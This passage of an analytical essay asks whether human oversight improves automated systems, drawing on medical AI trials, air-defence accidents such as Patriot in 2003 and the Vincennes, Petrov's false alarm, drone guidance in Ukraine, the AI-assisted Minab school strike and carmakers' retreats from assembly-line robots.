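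This objection applies equally to doctors. If better diagnoses don't always help patients, a doctor who improves the AI's diagnoses may not help patients either. That is a good reason to run trials that follow real patients under three arrangements (doctor alone, doctor with AI, and AI alone). The breast-screening trials came closest, but a person still decided whom to recall.

An AI model's rare errors matter as well as its average score. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a 2025 test in which specialists judged 31 language models on 100 real consultations. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Models' scores on medical knowledge tests only moderately predicted their safety. These models too are older than today's, but a health service that wants to replace its doctors with AI should measure this kind of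 error directly.

### Payment, liability and licences

Doctors' place in the system depends only partly on these results. The *JAMA* paper, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, also describes obstacles to care without a clinician. Payment systems have no category for it, and both regulation and liability assume that a human is supervising.

A rule that pays for consultations only when a doctor takes part could by itself keep doctors employed. Suppose a clinic receives $100 for a consultation and the doctor's time costs $40. Without the doctor, the clinic saves $40 but loses the $100 fee. It would keep the doctor even if the AI did better alone, and so would its competitors. We therefore couldn't tell from doctors' continued employment in such a market whether they improve care.

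Most of the harm from a missed diagnosis is an external cost, because it falls on the patient, but the threat of a lawsuit puts some of that cost back on the clinic or the doctor. Emanuel told Southwick that it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake when a clinic uses AI alone, and that he expects the public to forgive deaths caused by machines less readily than deaths caused by people. A cautious clinic may therefore keep a doctor partly to have somebody who can take responsibility. The AMA supports this role, writing in its August 2026 framework that physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions suited to each patient (quoted in Southwick).

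According to Kelly and colleagues, the National Health Service requires two human readers for each mammogram in British breast screening, so replacing even one of them with AI would require a change in national guidelines. The screening software would also need to change. At the time of their study, it could not record an AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply.

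The pressure to relax that rule comes mainly from a staff shortage. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Warren and colleagues cite a forecast that the gap will reach 40% by 2028. In their study, using AI as one of the two readers would have cut total reading time by about 40%, even with 53% more arbitrations. So a screening service without competitors can have as strong a reason to remove a human check as a firm that has many competitors.

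Emanuel does see one lasting job for doctors who can work without AI, which is treating patients when a power cut or cyberattack takes down a hospital's computers. For everyday work, Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter have proposed licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed, Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports. A licence could let regulators approve an AI for some tasks and not others, and withdraw that approval if its results got worse.

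## Have human decisions made automated weapons work better?

No army is known to have tested automated weapons the way researchers have tested breast screening, by randomly assigning some air defence batteries to fire automatically and others to wait for a person's approval. The evidence comes from accident inquiries, military rules and war reporting. Most of it concerns disasters, because an operator who correctly holds fire rarely prompts an investigation. It can show how human control failed or succeeded in particular cases, but not how often it does either.

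### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements. Nine were against missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three crew members.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the human side. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to study what went wrong. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is only on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

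Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the early 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that height, hesitating could have let a warhead through, and there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a radar track is much easier to misclassify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War they had to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for a person to work through each engagement, so they switched the automatic mode on. The Army was very pleased with the results, according to Hawley, and then cut its crews' training and experience level. In 1992 he wrote a paper to support his argument that the Army should be cautious about using Patriot in automatic mode. A member of the team that investigated the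 2003 accidents told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

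Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to ready their launchers, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor's own radar picked up the F-18.

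An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crew probably didn't know they had fired at an aircraft. They saw a track labelled as a missile, and their training had taught them to believe the label. The officer had the authority to stop the engagement, but it was of little use because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, which mode the batteries were in, and so didn't realise that the system was about to act.

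Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This fits the override rule, since a crew that accepts every classification adds nothing to what the machine does alone. He also doubts that better training would be enough. A general had asked how to keep crews alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision.

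Two of the 11 shots were wrong, but such errors were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of allied flights in the war at about 41,000. There was roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 flights, and many flights passed more than one battery. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots. The crews could have helped most by knowing where friendly aircraft were supposed to be, which the radar track didn't show.

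After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, banned them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war. We can't tell whether the ban did more good than harm, because no more ballistic missiles came. If one had, it might well have landed before permission arrived. It matters that the ban came from the Air Force, because the Army's batteries had endangered other services' aircrews, a harm that fell outside the Army, and one of those services had the power to make the Army stop.

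### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and, like the Army's Patriot, can fire automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. Training, procedures and certification can make similar technology work very differently.

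In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies military technology, explains that Navy crews write rules before a mission for what Aegis may do by itself against each kind of threat, and the captain approves them. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. The Navy's approach moves some human decisions to before the mission, when people have time to think.

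Human control of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* didn't prevent it from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had just taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, and the crew took it for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

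The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly and attributed the misreading to stress and the expectation of an attack. Later investigations also blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat. So a person could reach the right answer from the information available that morning, at least on a ship that was not in a gunfight.

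Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against the automation. That is fair as far as the altitude is concerned, but Aegis in automatic mode would not necessarily have held fire. The result would have depended on the rules the crew had set, and a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came too close might also have brought down the airliner.

The Patriot crews in Iraq believed a false classification, and the crew of the *Vincennes* in the Gulf disregarded a correct altitude reading. More scepticism of the machine would have helped in Iraq but might have made things worse in the Gulf. Operators need to know which of the machine's outputs are reliable. Patriot measured a track's speed and height well but was poor at identifying the object. Since 2003, the Army has taught crews to question the system's classifications, which is closer to what they need than general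 advice to trust it less.

The Navy's approach also failed in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. Aegis ships had been defending against drones and missiles there for more than a year, so one mistake is weak evidence about their error rate. But it shows that the Navy had not solved the problem the Army had in 2003.

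### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known success of human judgment over a military machine involved a warning system, not a weapon that could fire by itself. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at the command centre for a new system of early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, and then of four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

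Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he hadn't been sure he was right.

Petrov's doubt was reasonable. Suppose that a warning system produces one false alarm a year and that the chance of a real attack is 1% a year. Even if the system never misses a real attack, about 99% of its alarms will be false. The small number of missiles made an attack even less likely. Petrov took all this into account, unlike the satellites' software.

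We don't know what would have happened if he had reported an attack. His job was to pass on warnings, and several people above him would have had to believe this one before anybody launched a missile. They might have waited for the radars too. Other people would still have made the decision without him, so his case doesn't compare human judgment with full automation.

Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a convincing machine error under great pressure, but not how often people would, which the override rule requires us to know. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a nuclear war started by an officer's wrong confirmation might leave no one to record it. Petrov isn't the only example. American warning computers falsely showed large Soviet attacks in 1979, because of a training program, and in 1980, because of a faulty chip. Both times, staff checked the satellites and radars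 directly and found no sign of an attack.

The American cases suggest that catching a false alarm doesn't have to depend on having an exceptional officer on duty. In all three, an independent sensor either showed no attack or failed to confirm one. A military can write a check against independent sensors into its procedures, and software can carry out much of it. People are still needed to notice what the procedures leave out, for example that a first strike with only five missiles makes no sense.

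### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the department rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

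The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis provide this kind of defense.

The word "appropriate" sensibly allows for different situations, since a battery facing a ballistic missile can't wait as long as a drone crew watching a house, but it also makes the rule hard to break. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence systems, which nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on how the military built or used them, and officials would say they met it if anyone at all was at the controls. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that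 no one can even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants more automated weapons quickly. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. The reason, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, is that the purchasing system isn't keeping pace with technological change. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command. Buying weapons faster leaves less time to train crews, and crew training is where the Army went wrong with Patriot, though faster buying needn't mean giving up human approval.

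A treaty could limit what all sides automate. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the diplomat preparing the talks proposed that members negotiate a treaty, with a draft due by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject.

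The convention's review conference agreed to less than that on 21 November. Experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, said it regretted the outcome (ICRC (2026)).

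The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, and it at least commits governments to producing a text. But countries that fear a rival's autonomous weapons would gain little from a treaty the rival hasn't joined. For now, each military decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

### Guidance and choice of targets in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of an enemy forcing people out of part of a decision. Both sides use large numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using video from the drone's camera. Each side also jams the radio links between the other's pilots and drones, often just before a drone reaches its target. Developers responded with software that can take over for the last stretch. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading for it even if the link fails.

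Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that automated guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would mean roughly five times as many hits from the same number of drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported the same year that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their target. If the other 20–40% got through without automated guidance, Bondar's rate of 70–80% with it would be about two to four times as high.

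None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Software makers have a reason to quote their best results, and armies may give the improved drones to their best pilots. Jamming also varies along the front and from month to month. But even a doubling would be a strong incentive to automate this stage, because an army that refused would need many more drones and pilots to do the same damage.

Software has been less useful for finding targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The outlet also cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, the US military's AI-supported targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then,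 so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

People have therefore kept the part of the job they did better, and software has taken over the part that jamming prevented them from doing. But in 2023 the company behind the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without a human in control.

Even when a pilot chooses the target, the software reduces the pilot's ability to stop the strike. If the link to the drone is down and a civilian walks into view, nobody can call it off. The pilot approved the strike based on what was visible some seconds earlier. This hardly matters for an armoured vehicle in an empty field, but it could matter a great deal in a town.

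Armies have also countered jamming in a way that keeps the pilot in control. Russia, and then Ukraine, began using drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but the pilot can steer until the end of the flight. So competition put drones that depended on a radio link at a disadvantage, whether or not a person was flying them. Armies responded both by replacing the pilot for the last stretch and by protecting the pilot's connection.

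### The Minab school strike

Patriot crews and drone pilots often have only seconds to check a target. The officers who prepared the American strikes on Iran in 2026 had much longer, and their target was fixed, but they still made a catastrophic mistake.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible.

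The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016 and that it later had public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that data to set the coordinates. They should have checked such old information against newer images. Officials told the newspaper that the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

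Later reports were more critical of the commanders. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had approved the strikes by bypassing database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

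Reports since September have given AI a larger role in the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

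These accounts can all be true. Maven may have recommended a target based on a label that people had failed to update, and a person may then have approved it without looking at a recent image. Better object recognition might not have helped, because a system can identify a building correctly and still be wrong about who uses it now. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so we can't say how much each failure contributed, or whether the officers would have checked more carefully if the recommendation had come from a colleague.

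Something similar happened without AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building from outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified it. Adding reviewers does little to prevent such mistakes if each one relies on the previous reviewer's work.

Maven most likely contributed by increasing the number of targets. It helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have exceedingly little time to review each one. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, hundreds of locations were reportedly added to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, which gave people more to review.

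But a check may still have been possible. If comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image took half an hour, 50 analysts could do it in ten hours. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with military commands. A full review would take longer than half an hour, but even a brief look might have revealed a playground. The United States also chose when to start the war. Unlike a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, commanders were short of time largely because they wanted to hit so many targets at once.

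People overrode correct warnings that the data was old, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through soft blocks in 2022. A hard block might have saved the school by preventing anyone from approving a target until an analyst had compared it with a recent image. It would also have delayed attacks on real military sites with out-of-date files, and commanders would probably want some way around it in an emergency. They could require a named officer to sign for each exception, so that skipping the check is no longer the easiest option.

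*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence. This could work well if the software compares old files with new images, a tedious job that busy people evidently skip, but it will repeat the mistake if it draws on the same outdated database. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is nobody checking the results afterwards. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to investigators' findings.

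### What rivalry has automated

Competition has favored automation most strongly where a human decision would come too late or could not reach the weapon. This is why crews let Patriot engage ballistic missiles automatically and why software guides drones through jamming. An army that insisted on human control at those moments would lose the engagement, however well trained its soldiers were.

People have mostly kept the decisions about what counts as a target, when to switch on an automatic mode, and what the weapon may do without human approval, partly because recognition errors make weapons less effective. A weapon that can't tell friend from enemy may kill its own side, and a drone that can't recognise a camouflaged vehicle is wasted. This reason will weaken as recognition improves. Law and public opinion may still favour human approval, but current American rules allow much less of it.

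Militaries have the least incentive to check targets when a mistake would kill the other side's civilians. The Air Force restricted Patriot at once because allied aircrews were dying, but nobody in Minab had any authority over Central Command. Civilian deaths can still seriously harm a military by reducing its support at home or abroad, but that harm comes later and falls mostly on people other than the officer who skipped the check. A person can therefore keep the final say over a strike even after the military stops doing the checks that make human approval useful.

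## Why did Toyota, Tesla and Boeing keep people on the assembly line or bring them back?

Carmakers bear most of the consequences of their mistakes, unlike militaries, which rarely bear the full consequences of a mistaken strike. A carmaker has to repair faulty cars and may lose the customers who received them, so it has a strong reason to find out whether people or robots do a job better. Several carmakers have spent heavily on automation and later cut back on it.

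Most of these reversals were about labour, although popular accounts often treat them as victories for human judgment. A robot couldn't reliably fit a part, so the company paid a person to do it. That person isn't overseeing a machine, and the job will disappear once a robot can do it. Other workers are on the line for their judgment, to notice faults, stop the work and find the cause. Toyota is the best-known company that relies on workers' judgment, whereas Tesla and Boeing mainly needed people for manual work.

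### Why any worker at Toyota can stop the line

Toyota calls its approach jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". The idea goes back to an 1896 power loom that Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota Group, equipped with a device that stopped it when a thread broke. An ordinary loom kept weaving faulty cloth after a break, so somebody had to watch it, whereas Toyoda's needed attention only when it stopped.

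Toyota's car plants apply the same principle. When a machine detects a fault, it stops and a signboard called an andon lights up, so workers know where to go. Workers who notice a fault themselves can pull a cord that lights the same board. With jidoka, Toyota designed its machines so that workers don't have to watch them all day, a task Hawley thought people were very bad at when he studied Patriot crews.

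When a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving to a fixed position while a supervisor hurries over to help, according to a Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). If they solve the problem before the car leaves the workstation, production continues, according to Toyota UK. Otherwise the whole line pauses.

Because of this delay, a false alarm costs little. Helper and Henderson (2014) write in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* that stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Suppose a needless pull wastes $1 of a supervisor's time and a justified pull saves $99 in later repairs. By the override rule, pulling the cord pays off if workers are right more than 1% of the time. If every pull stopped the line for a minute, saving $99 would never make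 up for the lost profit.

Even a full stop can raise output in the long run. Suppose a worn clamp jams the line for two minutes every day. Workers can clear the jam each time, or they can stop the line once for 20 minutes to find and replace the clamp. After ten days the plant has made up the lost 20 minutes, and it gains two minutes of production every day after that.

Traditional mass-production plants make it easy to put off such repairs. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) explain in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* that these plants keep buffers, such as spare stock, extra workers and a large repair area, so the line can keep moving when something goes wrong. Buffers cost money and hide problems. Toyota keeps few buffers, so a fault soon disrupts the next stage and staff have to deal with it.

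Workers will use the cord only if they trust their managers. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers pulled it 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at Ford. Ford's workers very likely saw more than two problems a week. Helper and Henderson point out that no rulebook can list every situation that justifies a pull. Workers may stay silent for fear of punishment or pull the cord to get a rest, and supervisors may penalise even a justified pull. Knight Capital's staff were similarly unsure when they could stop their router.

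A General Motors (GM) factory in Fremont, California, became an unusual test of whether Toyota's methods depended on Japanese workers. Before GM closed it, the factory was one of the company's least productive, and unexcused absences often exceeded 20%. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture called NUMMI, and 99% of the assembly workers they hired had worked there for GM. Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable to Toyota's plants in Japan.

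The workforce was evidently not the main problem. But we can't tell from NUMMI's success how much the cord contributed, because Toyota's system also included broader training, teamwork and closer relations with suppliers. Workers who had already lost their jobs once also had good reason to make the new plant succeed.

### Robots or better organization?

A much larger comparison began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1986. MacDuffie and Krafcik compared 62 car plants around the world, measuring the hours of work needed to assemble a standardised car and the defects that the assembly plant could have prevented. They scored each plant on how closely it followed lean production, the approach Toyota pioneered, which combines small buffers with teamwork, training and worker responsibility for quality. They also measured the share of production steps each plant had automated. The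 table splits the plants at the average lean production score and the average level of automation.

| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

Plants with more automation did better under both systems, but the highly automated mass-production plants needed 36% more hours than the highly automated lean plants and had 61% more defects. The results for lean plants with little automation are the least reliable because there were only a few of them. The six best plants, all Japanese-owned, had automated 36% of their steps, compared with 16% in the group with the worst results. The study therefore supports combining good organization with robots rather than choosing people over robots.

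In an earlier article, from 1988, Krafcik found that a management index predicted productivity far better than the level of automation did, according to Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production* (2013). In the 1992 results, automation correlated slightly more strongly with hours per car than organization did (−0.67 against −0.59), but less strongly with defects (−0.41 against −0.63). Some of the link between automation and hours is unavoidable, because an automated step needs no direct labour.

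These are correlations from a single period, and the lean plants may have had other advantages, such as cars designed for easy assembly. The researchers combined many practices into one score, and no component of that score directly measured whether workers could stop the line. MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, later tested whether such practices work only as a bundle. If they do, installing a cord in a plant where managers punish people for using it would achieve little.

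### General Motors' expensive robots

GM made its biggest bet on automation in the 1980s. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on automation and acquisitions, which Helper and Henderson note was more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, hoped robots would cut labour costs and let GM catch up with Japanese carmakers.

Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* says that by 1985, despite the company's automation, GM's internal reports showed no change in the Japanese cost advantage. Some plants ran at half capacity because of computer faults. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, against 16.1 at Ford and as many as 57.7 at Toyota. That comparison is unfair to GM because it made over two-thirds of its own parts, but when researchers adjusted for such differences, its Framingham plant still needed nearly twice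 as many hours per car as Toyota's Takaoka plant.

At GM's new Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots sprayed paint on each other instead of the cars, and lines stopped for hours while technicians fixed the software. The plant's manager recalled that simply removing unproven technology improved production, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*. Between 1986 and 1991, defects per vehicle fell by 73% and productivity rose by 65%. The manager mostly credited employee involvement, though a new plant would probably have improved somewhat anyway as its staff gained experience.

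GM's share of the US market fell from 48% to 36% under Smith. Robots were only part of the reason, since customers also disliked the design and quality of GM's cars. GM's case also shows how slowly competition can work. The company could observe a better system at NUMMI from 1984, yet took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's methods consistently. One vice president told a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and copy it, but photographs of the cord couldn't explain why workers dared to pull it. A company that makes good use of workers' judgment may keep its advantage for a long time, even when its rivals can see what it does.

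### Tesla and Boeing change course

Car factories automated the easier work, such as welding, long ago. Around 1990, machines performed at least 80% of the steps in the body-welding shops that Jürgens compares in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*. In final assembly, where workers fit parts such as seats and wiring, machines performed 1.5% of the steps in the average American plant, 10% on Japan's most automated lines and 33% at Volkswagen's main plant.

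Volkswagen tried to automate much of the final assembly of its Golf in the 1980s. The system often broke down and couldn't cope with the growing number of models and options, and the company abandoned the concept in 1997. Toyota automated assembly at its Tahara plant, judged the attempt a failure and dismantled the equipment. In 2018 the company presented a new assembly hall at Takaoka with a single robot.

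Tesla then ran into similar trouble with its Model 3, in the same Fremont factory that NUMMI had once occupied. It aimed to make 2,500 cars a week by the end of March 2018 and 5,000 a week by the end of June, but by the end of March it was making only 2,020. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that excessive automation had been a mistake, as Korosec (2018) reports in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*. Tesla scrapped a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work. It made 5,000 cars in the last week of June, with the help of an extra assembly line in a tent.

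Musk also blamed the decision to put too much new technology into the car at once. Production had already risen about tenfold, from an average of fewer than 200 cars a week in late 2017, so part of the shortfall may have come from the usual problems of starting production. Tesla did not give up on robots, and when it paused production that April, it said it wanted to improve automation, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk Says 'Humans Are Underrated'*.

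Boeing dropped the robots it had introduced in 2015 to drill holes and install about 50,000 fasteners in the fuselage of its 777 airliner, work that mechanics had previously done by hand. It had struggled to synchronise the robots working on the inside and outside of each panel. Workers put in extra overtime and finished some jobs after the planes had left the factory, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line*.

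In mid-2019 Boeing began replacing these robots in the front and rear sections with "flex tracks". Mechanics attach a flexible track to the fuselage, an automated drill moves along it making the holes, and the mechanics insert the fasteners from the inside. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* describes this as a change in the type of automation, and says that robots still assemble the middle section. The company has an interest in defending its methods, but the details support that description. Mechanics had always worked alongside the robots to make up for what they couldn't do, and Boeing's spokesman said the new system needed less work by hand than the robots had. Boeing planned no change in total staffing.

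### Have robots caught up?

Factories are buying more robots. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, and its car industry installed 38% more than the year before, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). These totals don't show how many robots went into final assembly, as opposed to welding or painting. *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a highly automated Geely plant that can make up to 300,000 cars a year. A "lights-out" factory is supposed to run without people, but Xinhua doesn't say how many of the plant's robots work in final assembly or who, if anyone, fits the seats and wiring.

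The available figures for assembly are less dramatic. Kia's new Evo Plant in South Korea has automated 27% of assembly, and people still have to handle soft, flexible materials, according to *사람 손 남은 자동차 공장···피지컬 AI가 이마저 넘을까* (권, 2026). Volkswagen reported a higher share in 1991, although the two companies may count steps differently.

Humanoid robots are the most serious challenge to human labour in assembly. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that robots fitting self-tapping nuts at one station in Xiaomi's car plant now succeed 98% of the time, about one percentage point below people. On 1,000 cars, that would mean about 20 failures instead of about 10. The robots succeed 90% of the time at sorting parts. At the battery maker CATL, robots have replaced workers who moved and picked materials. Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in promoting robots,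 and they cover selected tasks, but two years earlier such robots mostly appeared in demonstrations.

Carmakers expect automation to advance further. Even Toyota plans to use humanoid robots across its plants from 2028, according to Youd (2026) in *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*. The electric carmaker Rivian wants robots to do 80% of its factory tasks eventually, starting with about 20%, Dnistran reports in *Rivian's New Robots Will Initially Handle 20% Of Factory Tasks*. Many of the new robots will start by feeding parts to other robots, a job people do now.

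Companies can also make the work easier for machines. Boeing switched to simpler fasteners in parts of the 777, and Jürgens notes that Tesla offers few hardware options, which avoids much of the variety that Volkswagen's automation couldn't handle. People's advantage over machines in assembly work has therefore narrowed but hasn't disappeared. The failures at Tahara and Fremont are poor evidence that it will last.

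Workers also contribute judgment. If a robot fits 98% of nuts correctly, a person or another machine still has to find the other 2% and work out what went wrong. Cameras and sensors can find many of these faults, as Toyoda's loom detected broken threads. Toyota maintains that only people can improve a process, however good the machines become. That was obviously true of looms, but it is much less certain for software that can search fault records for causes. Even if it stops being true, a carmaker can keep the cord with little risk, because stopping an assembly line is usually safe, unlike suddenly stopping a chemical plant.

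## Do operators and pilots make automated plants and aircraft safer?

Suddenly shutting down a chemical plant, unlike stopping an assembly line, can cause an accident, and pilots can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. A person or an automatic system has to stay in control while the crew works out what is wrong.

In automated plants and aircraft, software usually runs the process from second to second, while a person sets its targets, watches the results and handles whatever the software can't. Engineers call this supervisory control. On an airliner, for example, the autopilot flies most of the route. The pilots choose the altitude, steer around storms and fly the aircraft themselves if the autopilot disconnects.

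### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that partial automation leaves operators with the hardest tasks and the least practice at them. Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so the operator has to do the rest.

Automation leaves the operator mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no reliable way to check those decisions.

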